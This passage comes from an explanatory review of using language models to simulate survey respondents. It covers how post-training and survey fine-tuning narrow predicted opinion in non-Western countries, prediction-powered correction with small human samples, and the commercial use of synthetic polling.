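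The 25 people still have to be a random sample of the population, because volunteers from an online panel would again bias the prediction toward people with internet access. But a researcher who can reach 25 random villagers can also ask them the question directly. In the test by Ivetta and colleagues described earlier, the average of only 16 real respondents was usually closer to the truth than the synthetic average. Value personas might have done better than the basic personas in that test, but nobody has compared them with a handful of interviews. Building personas therefore makes the most sense when the researcher expects to need answers to many later questions, including unforeseen ones.

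Old survey data may also be good enough, at least for a few years. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from answers that members of a Dutch panel gave before 2023, then predicted the same people's later answers. On questions from 2023, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of each person's earlier answers plus the ones most relevant to the question. The old answers also improved the predicted distributions, especially on stable subjects such as family, politics and religion.

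Accuracy hardly differed by sex, age or household stage in this study, but it was lowest for people with unusual patterns of answers. Jia and colleagues did not compare people by education, income or internet use, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy for the groups most affected by the digital divide. The Netherlands is also an easy case because the same people there answer detailed questionnaires year after year. Some of the data on values that Tao and colleagues used for other countries may date back to 2005.

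Researchers could test this in countries with little training text by building personas from one wave of the World Values Survey and using them to predict answers in the next. On questions that appear in both waves, the personas would have to predict the new result more accurately than simply repeating the old national one. Value personas could help an under-surveyed country most on new questions, which have no old result to repeat.

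## Retraining the model

Unlike prompting, which changes a model's input, retraining changes the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Commercial assistants have already gone through post-training, a kind of retraining that turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions. Researchers can train a model further on real survey answers, which is called survey fine-tuning. Post-training tends to make predicted opinions less varied, especially outside the West. Survey fine-tuning usually makes predictions more accurate, but it can either restore variety or reduce it further, depending on the method.

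### How post-training narrows the range of opinion

Ziaei measured this in the 12-country World Values Survey test described earlier. The personas covered age, sex, country, values, trust in others and religion. The six questions included how much confidence the person had in the government and whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. Each model gave 10,000 test answers.

The most useful comparison is between four stages of the same model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is available without post-training, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, published each version it made while turning that model into an assistant called Tulu 3.

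| Stage | Correct answers | Spread ratio, all countries | Spread ratio, WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests with good replies. It halved the spread of the model's answers and raised accuracy by less than one point. It also created an inequality, because the model kept 81% of the human spread in WEIRD countries but only 43% elsewhere. The later training stages changed little.

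This makes it harder to attribute unequal predictions to unequal web text, because the raw model had learned from the same text and showed no such gap. The text may still contribute if a model that has learned little about Nigerians relies on a stereotype once post-training has made it more consistent. Ziaei considers a shortage of text plausible but did not measure it.

Some of the lost spread was noise, since the raw model's answers varied more than people's do and its average error was larger than after instruction tuning (1.12 steps on the answer scale, compared with 0.93). Even so, its predicted distributions were closer to the human ones than any other model's in the study. The prompt format may also explain part of the drop, because the raw model received a text to complete and the later versions received a chat message.

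### Why rewards favour the majority

Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% no. If training scores a model on how well it predicts each person's answer, the expected score is

Σ pₖ × log qₖ,

where pₖ is the share of people who give answer k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The score is highest when the two are equal, so the best model answers yes 60% of the time.

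Post-training also uses rewards, which make a model more likely to give the replies that human raters or automatic tests prefer. The expected reward is

Σ qₖ × rₖ,

where rₖ is the reward for answer k. It is highest when the model always gives the answer with the largest reward, even if another answer earns almost as much. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best probabilities are then proportional to

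sₖ × exp(rₖ / β),

where sₖ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. With a small β, a slight preference becomes a near-certainty.

Ziaei's own survey fine-tuning shows how strong this effect can be. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer that someone else had given. In the example, "yes" would be the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs, which corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4). Ziaei set β to 0.05. If the starting model were evenly split, the odds of "yes" after complete training would be

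(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/0.05) = 1.5²⁰,

or about 3,300 to 1. A single pass through the data, as in this experiment, need not go that far, but it pushes the model in that direction.

Rewards cannot explain the first drop in the table, because instruction tuning does not use them. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest that a post-trained model behaves like an assistant playing a person, which makes all its personas resemble the assistant. They compared three pairs of models, with one model in each pair post-trained and the other not, on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. In one test, the models gave interview answers as members of a group, such as Republicans, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the other test, the models directly stated the percentage of the group that would give each answer. The table shows the share of answers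 placed wrongly by the largest pair, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models.

| | Interview answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Without post-training | 27% | 22% |
| With post-training | 43% | 19% |

Post-training made the simulated respondents much worse but slightly improved the direct estimates, so it seems to suppress varied answers without erasing what the model has learned about how opinions vary. The raw model's respondents were not good either. They misplaced 27% of answers, the same as giving every option an equal share, although they did better than equal shares when the measure took the size of each mistake into account.

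Ziaei found a similar pattern with GPT-4o. When the model produced a distribution of answers for each persona and a program drew one at random, the spread ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, and the gap between WEIRD and other countries almost disappeared. But the answers were now too varied, and the share of correct ones fell from 51% to 40%.

Removing safety training does not reliably restore the variation missing from a model's predictions. Ku and colleagues tested two models with and without safety training. Without it, the ratio of predicted to real variation rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in one model and fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in the other.

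### Training on whole distributions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models to predict the distribution of a country's survey answers. The prompt asks how someone from a named country would answer a World Values Survey question and lists the options by letter. The next token should be one of these letters, so the model's probabilities for them form a predicted distribution. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the real one. For Andorra, for example, the target for a question about interest in politics is 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all.

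The training data covered 150 questions in 46 countries. Cao and colleagues then tested the models on 61 new questions, all about politics, and on countries left out of the training data, including eight in Africa. As a check, they also replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Test | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, right country named |
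|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Predictions improved in every test, and on new questions they improved as much for the African countries as for the countries in the training data. But more than 80% of the improvement for African countries on new questions remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer survey questions, and much less about how countries differ. With or without training, the models predicted smaller differences between countries than exist.

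For a country without a survey, an obvious alternative to retraining is to average other countries' answers to the same question. Cao and colleagues report that this method scored only 0.51 in Africa. That is hard to believe, because their trained model scored 0.83 on the same questions even with a random country in the prompt. It is therefore unclear whether the trained model predicts better than a simple average.

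Retraining made up for the effect of post-training on these predictions. Before retraining, the raw version of Llama 3 scored 0.77 on average and the assistant version scored 0.61. Afterwards, they scored 0.81 and 0.82.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for social groups in the United States. They trained models on more than 3,200 Pew questions and tested them on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Llama 3 70B's error, measured as a Wasserstein distance, fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Predicting equal shares for every answer would give an error of 0.208, and two samples of real respondents differed by 0.033. Predictions improved for both large and small groups, and for groups that were not in the training data.

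Survey fine-tuning can also make predictions less accurate when a survey is unfamiliar. An earlier version of Imam's model had an error of 6.2% on a transit operator's survey, compared with 5.1% for the figures it was supposed to improve. Imam's remedy is a rule that switches off the model's adjustments in surveys where they don't help. But setting the rule requires real answers to some of the survey's questions, so it can't work for a population that nobody has surveyed.

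*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) compares fine-tuned models with the distribution in their own training data. This is a sensible baseline because a small survey collected for fine-tuning is already an estimate of opinion, so a model that only reproduces it adds nothing.

### A more accurate model that erased disagreement

Ziaei fine-tuned Tulu 3 with DPO on 100,000 answers to 15 other World Values Survey questions. The resulting model was the most accurate in the study, at 57.9%, compared with 49.7% before fine-tuning and 52.6% for always giving each question's most common answer. But the overall spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and the drop was very uneven.

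| Country | Correct answers | Spread ratio | Spread ratio of a perfect best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The spread of the model's answers was 70% to 87% of the human spread in the five WEIRD countries and 11% in Nigeria. The last column shows how much the answers would vary if the model made the best possible single guess from each persona. In Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, the model's actual answers varied less than this, so they didn't reflect differences that the personas described. In Britain and the United States, they varied about twice as much as the best guesses would, so the higher ratios there don't show that the model correctly predicted who disagreed with whom.

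One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The model predicted "never" for all 1,544 people in the test, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Someone planning a campaign against domestic violence could not learn from these predictions how many Kenyans accept it, or which Kenyans do.

Ziaei tried to restore the spread by raising the temperature from 0 to 1. At 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, while at 1 it samples from its unchanged probabilities. Only 3.7% of the answers changed, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model's probabilities must therefore already have been concentrated on single answers, as the calculation for DPO would suggest. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1.

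Reinforcement learning did not help either. Ziaei tried it on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Rewarding exact matches changed almost nothing. A second reward gave more points to answers that were more common in the respondent's country. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21, because always giving the most common answer earns the most points.

Mixing two models worked better. Ziaei took about 5% of the answers at random from the untuned Qwen model and the rest from the fine-tuned Tulu model. On the data reserved for this test, the overall spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, while accuracy fell by about one point. The predicted distributions also moved slightly closer to the human ones. Much of the added spread is probably noise, though, because the untuned model was right only 39% of the time.

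The Qwen models are an exception to the inequality between countries. With most training methods, their spread ratios for WEIRD and other countries differed by no more than 0.08, and after ordinary supervised training on survey answers, both were 0.68. The inequality is therefore avoidable, but equal spread does not guarantee accuracy, since the supervised version of Qwen produced distributions considerably further from the human ones than the fine-tuned Tulu model did.

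### Whether the results conflict

Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on survey data improved predictions for African countries, while Ziaei found that it erased most of the predicted disagreement among Nigerians. Both findings can be true because the studies predicted different things. Cao and colleagues predicted one distribution of answers for a whole country, which does not show which Nigerians hold which view. Ziaei predicted one answer for each person and measured how much those answers varied.

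Both studies also found that models predicted majority opinion relatively well in Nigeria and Ethiopia. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the models identified the most common answer in these two countries almost 80% of the time on questions from the training set, more often than in the other African countries. Ziaei's model was more accurate for Nigeria and Ethiopia than for the United States.

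The training goals also differed. Cao and colleagues rewarded a model for matching every share, while DPO pushed Ziaei's model towards the majority answer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide evidence that ordinary training on survey answers can restore diversity. They measured the chance that two random answers to the same question are identical,

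C = Σ pₖ²,

which is 0.5 for an even split between two answers and 0.82 for a split of 90 to 10. Before training, three of their four small models had typical values 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as real people's, with the worst results on the World Values Survey. After about 3,000 training examples, the median for every model and survey was within 10% of the human level. The paper also proves that

|Cₘ − Cₕ| ≤ √KL,

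where Cₘ and Cₕ are the values for the model and for people, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the human one. Training that brings the divergence close to zero must therefore bring the diversity close to the human level too.

The median can be good even when results for a country like Nigeria are poor, and Skobelev and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 60 respondents. Their measure, C, also doesn't account for which answer is more common. A model that predicts 30% support and 70% opposition gets exactly the right value of C when the true figures are 70% support and 30% opposition. Very small training sets were also risky because they made the model with the most realistic diversity worse before it recovered.

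By contrast, *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), a study of six models and respondents from 14 countries, found that training made personas from different countries answer more alike, even though it brought the models' answers closer to people's. Real people from different countries differed by an average of 37.9 on a 100-point scale. The models' personas differed by 17.5 to 31.2 before training and by less than 11 afterwards. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data did not prevent this. For one Nigerian persona, the match with human answers got worse in every model family, falling from 51.5 to 37.6 in the worst case.

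Differences in how the researchers measured the answers could explain much of this disagreement. Skobelev and colleagues examined the model's probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues scored single answers, which can miss differences of opinion that the probabilities still contain. Zhang and colleagues also trained on only 20 people per country, who may not have covered the range of opinion there.

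A direct test would be to train the same model on the same answers in two ways, with DPO and on whole distributions, and then measure the spread within each country from both the probabilities and the single answers. None of these papers does this. Until someone does, anyone who needs to represent minorities is safer training on distributions and drawing answers from the resulting probabilities.

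### Models for under-served languages

A model fine-tuned on survey answers may still have seen little text from the people who gave them. Some governments and companies are trying to supply that text. According to the European Commission, Latvian makes up 0.09% of Common Crawl, Irish 0.07% and Maltese 0.03%, and the least-represented half of the EU's 24 official languages together account for 2.4%. The Commission's translation department therefore continued training Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, on texts from the EU institutions. These texts included at least a billion tokens in each low-resource language.

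The Commission released the model in July 2026. Slator (2026), a news site covering the translation industry, reports that the model outperformed the original Mixtral in every language tested. That test used institutional texts, and neither Slator nor the Commission mentions a test on public opinion. The Commission's new benchmark, EU MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, so it would not measure how well the model predicts public opinion either.

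These texts may also do little to improve predictions of opinion, because they are laws, administrative documents and policy papers, professionally translated into the official languages. A directive has the same content in Latvian and Portuguese, so it can teach a model Latvian without teaching it what Latvians think or how their views differ from those of the Portuguese. However, the release includes a version without instruction tuning, which organisations in the EU could use to test survey fine-tuning in these languages.

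Researchers have tested regional models on opinion in India. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for Indian languages with six general ones. They used 94 questions on which Indian and American opinion differ, and measured each model's leaning as

L = [S(India) − S(US)] / [1 − S(India, US)],

where S(India) and S(US) are the similarity of the model's answers to those of each country, and S(India, US) is the similarity between the two countries. A value of 1 means a full leaning towards India and −1 a full leaning towards the United States.

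With English prompts, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest, scored about −0.22 and leaned further towards the United States than the general model its developers had started from. Asked about military rule, 53% of Indians considered it a good way to govern and 17% very bad, whereas Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". Asking the models to answer as an average Indian hardly changed the results, and Hindi prompts produced only small shifts.

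Chinese models are not clearly better than American ones at predicting Chinese opinion either. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* found no distinct advantage for DeepSeek. Qwen 2.5, another Chinese model, appeared to do better, but it tended to give the same answer for everyone.

The results for the Korean model K-EXAONE and the Arabic-trained AceGPT, described earlier, are more encouraging, but the Korean test did not cover politics, and GPT-3.5 still scored slightly higher than AceGPT on Egypt. No test has shown a regional model predicting political opinions in its own region better than the best general models.

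### What developers would need to publish

Developers of regional models usually report which languages their models cover. To judge whether a model might predict opinion, others would also need to know how much of its training text comes from each country and what kind of text it is. A total for Spanish does not show how much of the text Bolivians wrote, and a billion tokens of translated law are not equivalent to a billion tokens of local news and discussion. Developers often can't tell where the author of a web page lives, so they should report the share of text with no known country rather than guess its origin.

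A developer who fine-tunes a model on survey data should name the surveys, years, countries and questions in the training data. Without this list, nobody else can choose test data that the model was not trained on. Imam has not published such a list for his model.

Each population should have its own scores, reported with the number of human respondents and the score of a simple baseline. The scores should include the error in the overall distribution, the accuracy for individuals and the spread ratio within the country. Much of the data needed already exists. For example, the SimBench collection of Hu and colleagues includes 213 questions from Afrobarometer, a survey that interviewed 1,200 to 2,400 people in each of 39 African countries.

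Developers could also help by publishing the model before post-training and after each stage of it. Ziaei could trace the gap in Tulu 3 to instruction tuning because the Allen Institute for AI had done this. Outsiders can measure the gap in the finished GPT-4o, but they cannot find out which stage of training produced it.

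## Correcting predictions with human answers

Better prompts and further training are meant to make a model's answers more accurate. Rectification instead corrects the estimate calculated from them. The researcher interviews a small random sample of the population, has the model predict the same people's answers, and uses its average error to adjust its estimate for the whole population.

Many researchers instead test a model on some questions and then trust it on others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests cannot rule out systematic errors on the untested questions. Rectification doesn't require an accurate model, because the researcher measures the model's error on the question being studied.

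### The formula and an example

For an average or a percentage, the corrected estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)],

where f is the model's prediction, x̃ⱼ is one of N personas describing the population, xᵢ describes one of n human respondents, and yᵢ is that respondent's real answer. The first term is the ordinary synthetic estimate, and the second is the average error among the people interviewed.

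Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a population approve of the government. Among 200 real respondents, 52% approve, but the model predicted 68% for these people. That is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 70 − 16, or 54%.

Writing the same sum as 52 + (70 − 68) shows more clearly what the synthetic data contribute. The human answers alone give 52%. The model adds two points because it predicts slightly lower approval among the 200 respondents than in the whole population. If it gave everyone the same answer, the terms in brackets would cancel, leaving the human average. The survey-tuned model that Ziaei tested, which kept only 11% of the spread in human answers in Nigeria, comes close to giving everyone the same answer.

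The formula is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for problems from astronomy to census analysis. The method also works for quantities such as regression coefficients, and its confidence intervals require no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon applied it to research on human behaviour in what they call a mixed-subjects design, which helps researchers choose the cheapest mix of human participants and model predictions for a given precision. *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that does this for experiments.

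The method makes no assumptions about the model, but it does make some about the data:

- The human respondents must be a random sample of the population that the personas describe, or the researcher must be able to weight them to match it.
- The questions, answer options, model and prompt must be the same for both sets of predictions. Otherwise the error measured on the respondents is not the error in the main estimate.
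- The draws must be independent. Twenty interviews in one village provide less information than twenty across the country, and the model must not have been trained on the answers used to correct it.

Even then, the estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its errors average out over many possible samples. An estimate from a single sample of 200 people can still be far off by chance.

### How many interviews the predictions replace

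The human answers could have produced an unbiased estimate without a model, so the synthetic data are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

More personas shrink the first term but not the second, which depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person. The correction is easy to estimate if the model is 16 points too high for everyone, but it can be noisier than the human answers if the model is right about some people and wrong about others in no clear pattern.

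*PPI++*, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, addresses this problem. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies every prediction by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ × (f̄ₙₐₗₗ − f̄ₛₐₘₚₗₑ).

Here ȳ is the human average, and the terms in brackets are the model's average for all personas and for the people interviewed. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with very many personas and the best weight, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real answers within the population. The effective sample size, meaning the number of interviews that would give the same precision without a model, is therefore

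n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²).

The table applies these formulas to the 200 respondents in the example, assuming that the model predicts a yes or no for each person.

| Correlation ρ | Best weight λ | Corrected estimate with best weight | 200 people count as, with weight 1 | 200 people count as, with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 53.1% | 213 | 267 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 52.4% | 133 | 208 |
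| 0.08 | 0.09 | 52.2% | 116 | 201 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the predictions add as much precision as 67 more interviews would, reducing the margin of error from 6.9 points to 6.0. At 0.08, they add only as much as one more interview. Using the original formula with such a weak model would reduce precision as much as discarding 84 of the 200 interviews.

The lower correlations are realistic, and a high correlation between countries doesn't help here. In Wang's European test, the median correlation within countries reached only 0.08 even after the prompts named the ends of the answer scale. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite an average of 0.20 for digital twins built from at least 500 earlier answers per person.

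Generating more personas offers little further benefit. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 personas would make the 200 interviews count as 229, and 10,000 would make them count as 265, close to the limit of 267.

Rectification can remove the bias in estimates for any population, but it saves interviews only where the model already predicts individuals well. To get the precision of 267 ordinary interviews, a researcher would need 200 interviews in the first row of the table and 265 in the last, so a population that the model predicts badly still needs nearly as many interviews as an ordinary survey.

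### Gains in practice

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested rectification on three American survey questions. One asked what people had eaten in the past day, from which the researchers calculated average energy intake. The others asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four fairly small models predicted the answers, and the researchers corrected the predictions using 100 human answers per question.

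The study measured bias as the error in the average, divided by the true average. It reported a bias of 24% to 86% without correction, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used earlier or random answers instead of a language model. The language models' average errors were 35% or higher.

| How the model made its predictions | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, weight 1 | Bias, best weight | Gain in effective sample size, best weight |
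|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the survey's earlier waves | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Prompted with demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Prompted with personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

Rectification removed most of the bias with every method, including for the model that had been worst. But the last column shows that the model contributed little. Combined with the model's predictions, 100 people's answers were as precise as 101 to 107 answers alone on average, and as 114 in the best case, on the food question. The best weights for the model's predictions were low, averaging 0.15 for food, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. On the Supreme Court question, the "corrected simulation" was therefore almost entirely the average of 100 people's answers. A weight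 of 1 gave less precise estimates than using no model, equivalent to losing 32 to 43 of the 100 interviews.

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the model, as in the previous section, but they cannot use the same answers to correct its predictions. A model usually fits its training answers better than new ones, so a correction based on them would underestimate its errors and be too weak. With a budget of 1,000 answers to the food question, Krsteski and colleagues found the lowest bias when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning produced the largest gain in effective sample size, but with more bias and much more uncertainty. This test covered only one question, and the best split probably depends on the question.

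Other studies have found similarly modest gains. Broska, Howes and van Loon added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman and colleagues. When estimating an average, a correlation of about one third between predicted and human answers would produce the same gain. Better models should raise this correlation, but people's answers to the same question fluctuate, which limits how well any model can predict them.

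Kim and Cho compared a corrected synthetic panel with the human answers used to correct it. They fitted their own correction method to 30% of the South Korean survey data and tested it on the rest, in groups divided by sex and age. The average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 percentage points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for K-EXAONE. Using the same human answers without a model gave an error of 3.6 points.

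The synthetic panel did help when there were few human answers. With fewer than about 250 to 860 respondents, depending on the model and survey year, it beat a statistical method that pools human answers across groups, though by no more than 2.3 points. For one of the two models, it also helped with groups that had no respondents in the human sample.

### Where to spend the interviews

Even if the predictions replace few interviews, they can help a researcher decide where to conduct them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tested this in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, using a survey of economic behaviour and a large American election survey. When every question had the same number of respondents, correction with the best weight on the predictions reduced the squared error by only 3.6% in the economic survey and 1.5% in the election survey, compared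 with human answers alone. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of the 133 in the second.

Moving respondents to the questions on which the model helped least raised the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. The best number of respondents for question q is proportional to

√(w_q A_q / c_q),

where w_q is the question's importance, c_q is the cost of one answer, and A_q is the variance that remains after the best correction. With many personas, A_q is the variance of the human answers times 1 − ρ². Since ρ is unknown before the survey, Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a separate model to predict A_q from the wording of each question, using earlier surveys for which they had both human and synthetic answers. Bad guesses waste interviews but don't bias the results.

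A pollster could apply the same rule to groups instead of questions. Suppose two regions have equal populations and equally divided opinions, but correlations of 0.5 and 0.08. Out of 400 interviews, the rule would assign 186 to the first and 214 to the second. This slightly favours the badly predicted region, but higher interview costs there can easily reverse the advantage. If interviews in the second region cost four times as much, because it is remote or few people there have a phone, the rule halves the ratio of its interviews to the first region's. To counter this, a researcher has to give the second region more importance than its population alone would justify.

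### Borrowing from an earlier survey

A researcher who cannot afford new interviews may still have old ones. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Matching-LLM*, combine a model's predictions with answers from an earlier wave of the same survey. For each person in the latest World Values Survey samples from the United States and China, they found someone in the previous wave with similar demographics. They then averaged that person's old answer, H, with GPT-4o's prediction, L:

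M = hH + (1 − h)L.

The researchers chose the weight h that best reproduced the new answers to 14 questions. It was 0.23 for the United States and 0.31 for China. They then used these weights on six other questions about gender roles and family.

The combination of GPT-4o and the old survey was closer to the real average than GPT-4o alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the United States, it was also closer than the old survey alone on several questions, but in China the old survey alone was closer on all six. When Chinese respondents were asked whether men make better business executives than women, their average answer was 2.675 on a four-point scale. The old survey gave 2.674, GPT-4o 3.419 and the combination 3.188.

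Combining a model's prediction with an old survey works best when one is too high and the other too low. On whether divorce is justifiable, GPT-4o's prediction for Americans was 0.30 points too high and the old survey was almost a point too low, so the combination came within 0.01 points of the real average. On fare evasion in China, both were too high, and adding the old survey made the prediction worse.

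The way the weights were fitted may explain why the Chinese results relied so heavily on a poor model. The fitting minimised errors for individuals, and one person's old answer is a noisy guess at another's, even if the country's average has not changed. Suppose the old average is still exactly right, the matched people's answers are otherwise unrelated, and the model gives everyone the same answer, off by b. The best weight for the old survey is then

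h = b² / (b² + σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. If b is two thirds of σ, h is about 0.31, the weight fitted for China. For estimating the average, the right weight in this case would be 1. Fitting the weights to national averages instead would probably have favoured the old Chinese survey much more.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to the 2024 US presidential election, using past results in each state. It predicted 310 Republican electoral votes, against an actual 312. GPT-4o alone predicted 319, and past results alone gave 291. The near-perfect total overstates the method's accuracy, because it called two states wrongly and the errors almost cancelled. Past results alone also missed only two states. The researchers had also set h to 0.82, the lower end of a range of plausible values, although 0.90 fitted the 2020 election best.

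Unlike rectification, this method doesn't measure the model's current error, so it cannot guarantee an unbiased estimate. Researchers can use it in countries with at least one earlier survey, but the Chinese results show why they should first check whether the old survey alone is more accurate.

### Human samples that leave people out

Rectification does not remove bias in the human sample. Suppose 60% of a country's people are online and 40% are offline, and that 55% of online people and 40% of offline people support a law. True support is 49%. A model predicts 70% for both groups, and the researcher corrects it with a volunteer online panel, in which 55% support the law. The corrected estimate is 70 + (55 − 70), or 55%, which is six points too high.

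The estimate is much better than the original but still six points too high. A larger panel would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias. The model cannot correct it either, because the people underrepresented in the panel are also scarce in its training text.

Whether weighting can fix this depends on why people are missing. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, their correction had little bias when the decision to respond depended only on known characteristics, such as age and education, as long as they had correctly modelled either who responds or how people answer. When the decision to respond depended on the answers themselves, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in at most 0.2% of the simulations. Their method also requires a list of everyone invited, including those who refused, which a panel of volunteers doesn't have.

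### Groups and countries with different errors

A correction for the national total can make predictions worse for some groups. If the model's error is e_g for group g and ē for the whole population, subtracting ē from every group's estimate leaves an error of

e_g − ē.

Suppose a model overestimates support by 20 points among townspeople, who are three quarters of the population, and is exactly right about villagers. The average error is 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from both groups' estimates corrects the national total, but leaves the estimate five points too high for townspeople and makes it 15 points too low for villagers.

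Krsteski and colleagues found a milder version of this on the food question. When they shifted all the predictions to match the corrected total, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell for the other five groups they examined, including Black and Mexican Americans.

Researchers can correct the predictions for each group separately, using that group's own human answers, if they have enough of them. With 30 respondents and evenly divided opinion, the standard error is about nine points, and adding predictions from a model that predicts individuals poorly hardly reduces it. Researchers can also pool information across groups, as pollsters already do for small samples, but the estimate then depends partly on the assumption that the model makes similar errors for each group.

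Using one country's correction in another requires the same assumption, but there is less reason to believe it. In Wang's test, Qwen's answers were on average 0.36 points too high in Finland and 1.40 too high in Bulgaria. Applying Finland's correction to Bulgaria would leave the Bulgarian average 1.04 points too high, and applying Bulgaria's to Finland would make the Finnish average 1.04 points too low, almost three times Finland's original error.

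Corrections may not last even within a country. When Kim and Cho applied one year's correction to the next year's South Korean survey, the error fell, but the result was no better than simple alternatives such as repeating the previous year's figures. A country without recent surveys has no such figures to repeat, so a researcher there needs at least a small random sample of its people to check whether a borrowed correction has helped.

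## Deciding whether to use a prediction, and who bears its errors

Checking a prediction against even a small random sample takes time and money, and many people use synthetic samples to save both. Whether that is reasonable depends on how they use the result and whom a mistake would harm. A campaign that misreads voters loses votes itself, while a ministry's mistake mostly harms other people.

### Who uses synthetic samples

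In early 2026, the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem. According to 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, the figure came from simulated respondents that the company Aaru had created for the organisation Heartland Forward. Axios added a clarification only later (The Straits Times, *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, 2026).

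Larger companies are entering the market too. The survey platform Qualtrics lets clients combine synthetic and human panels, and Simile, a company that builds AI systems to predict human behaviour, raised $100 million in February 2026. Gallup has partnered with Simile to create thousands of digital twins. Other firms refuse to join them, including the survey company Verian, which argues in *What is “Synthetic Sample”* that synthetic answers cannot replace human ones in work on public policy.

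Campaigns mostly want speed. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer arrives within minutes. Porter thinks the main danger is that it sounds reasonable, because a ridiculous one would do little harm.

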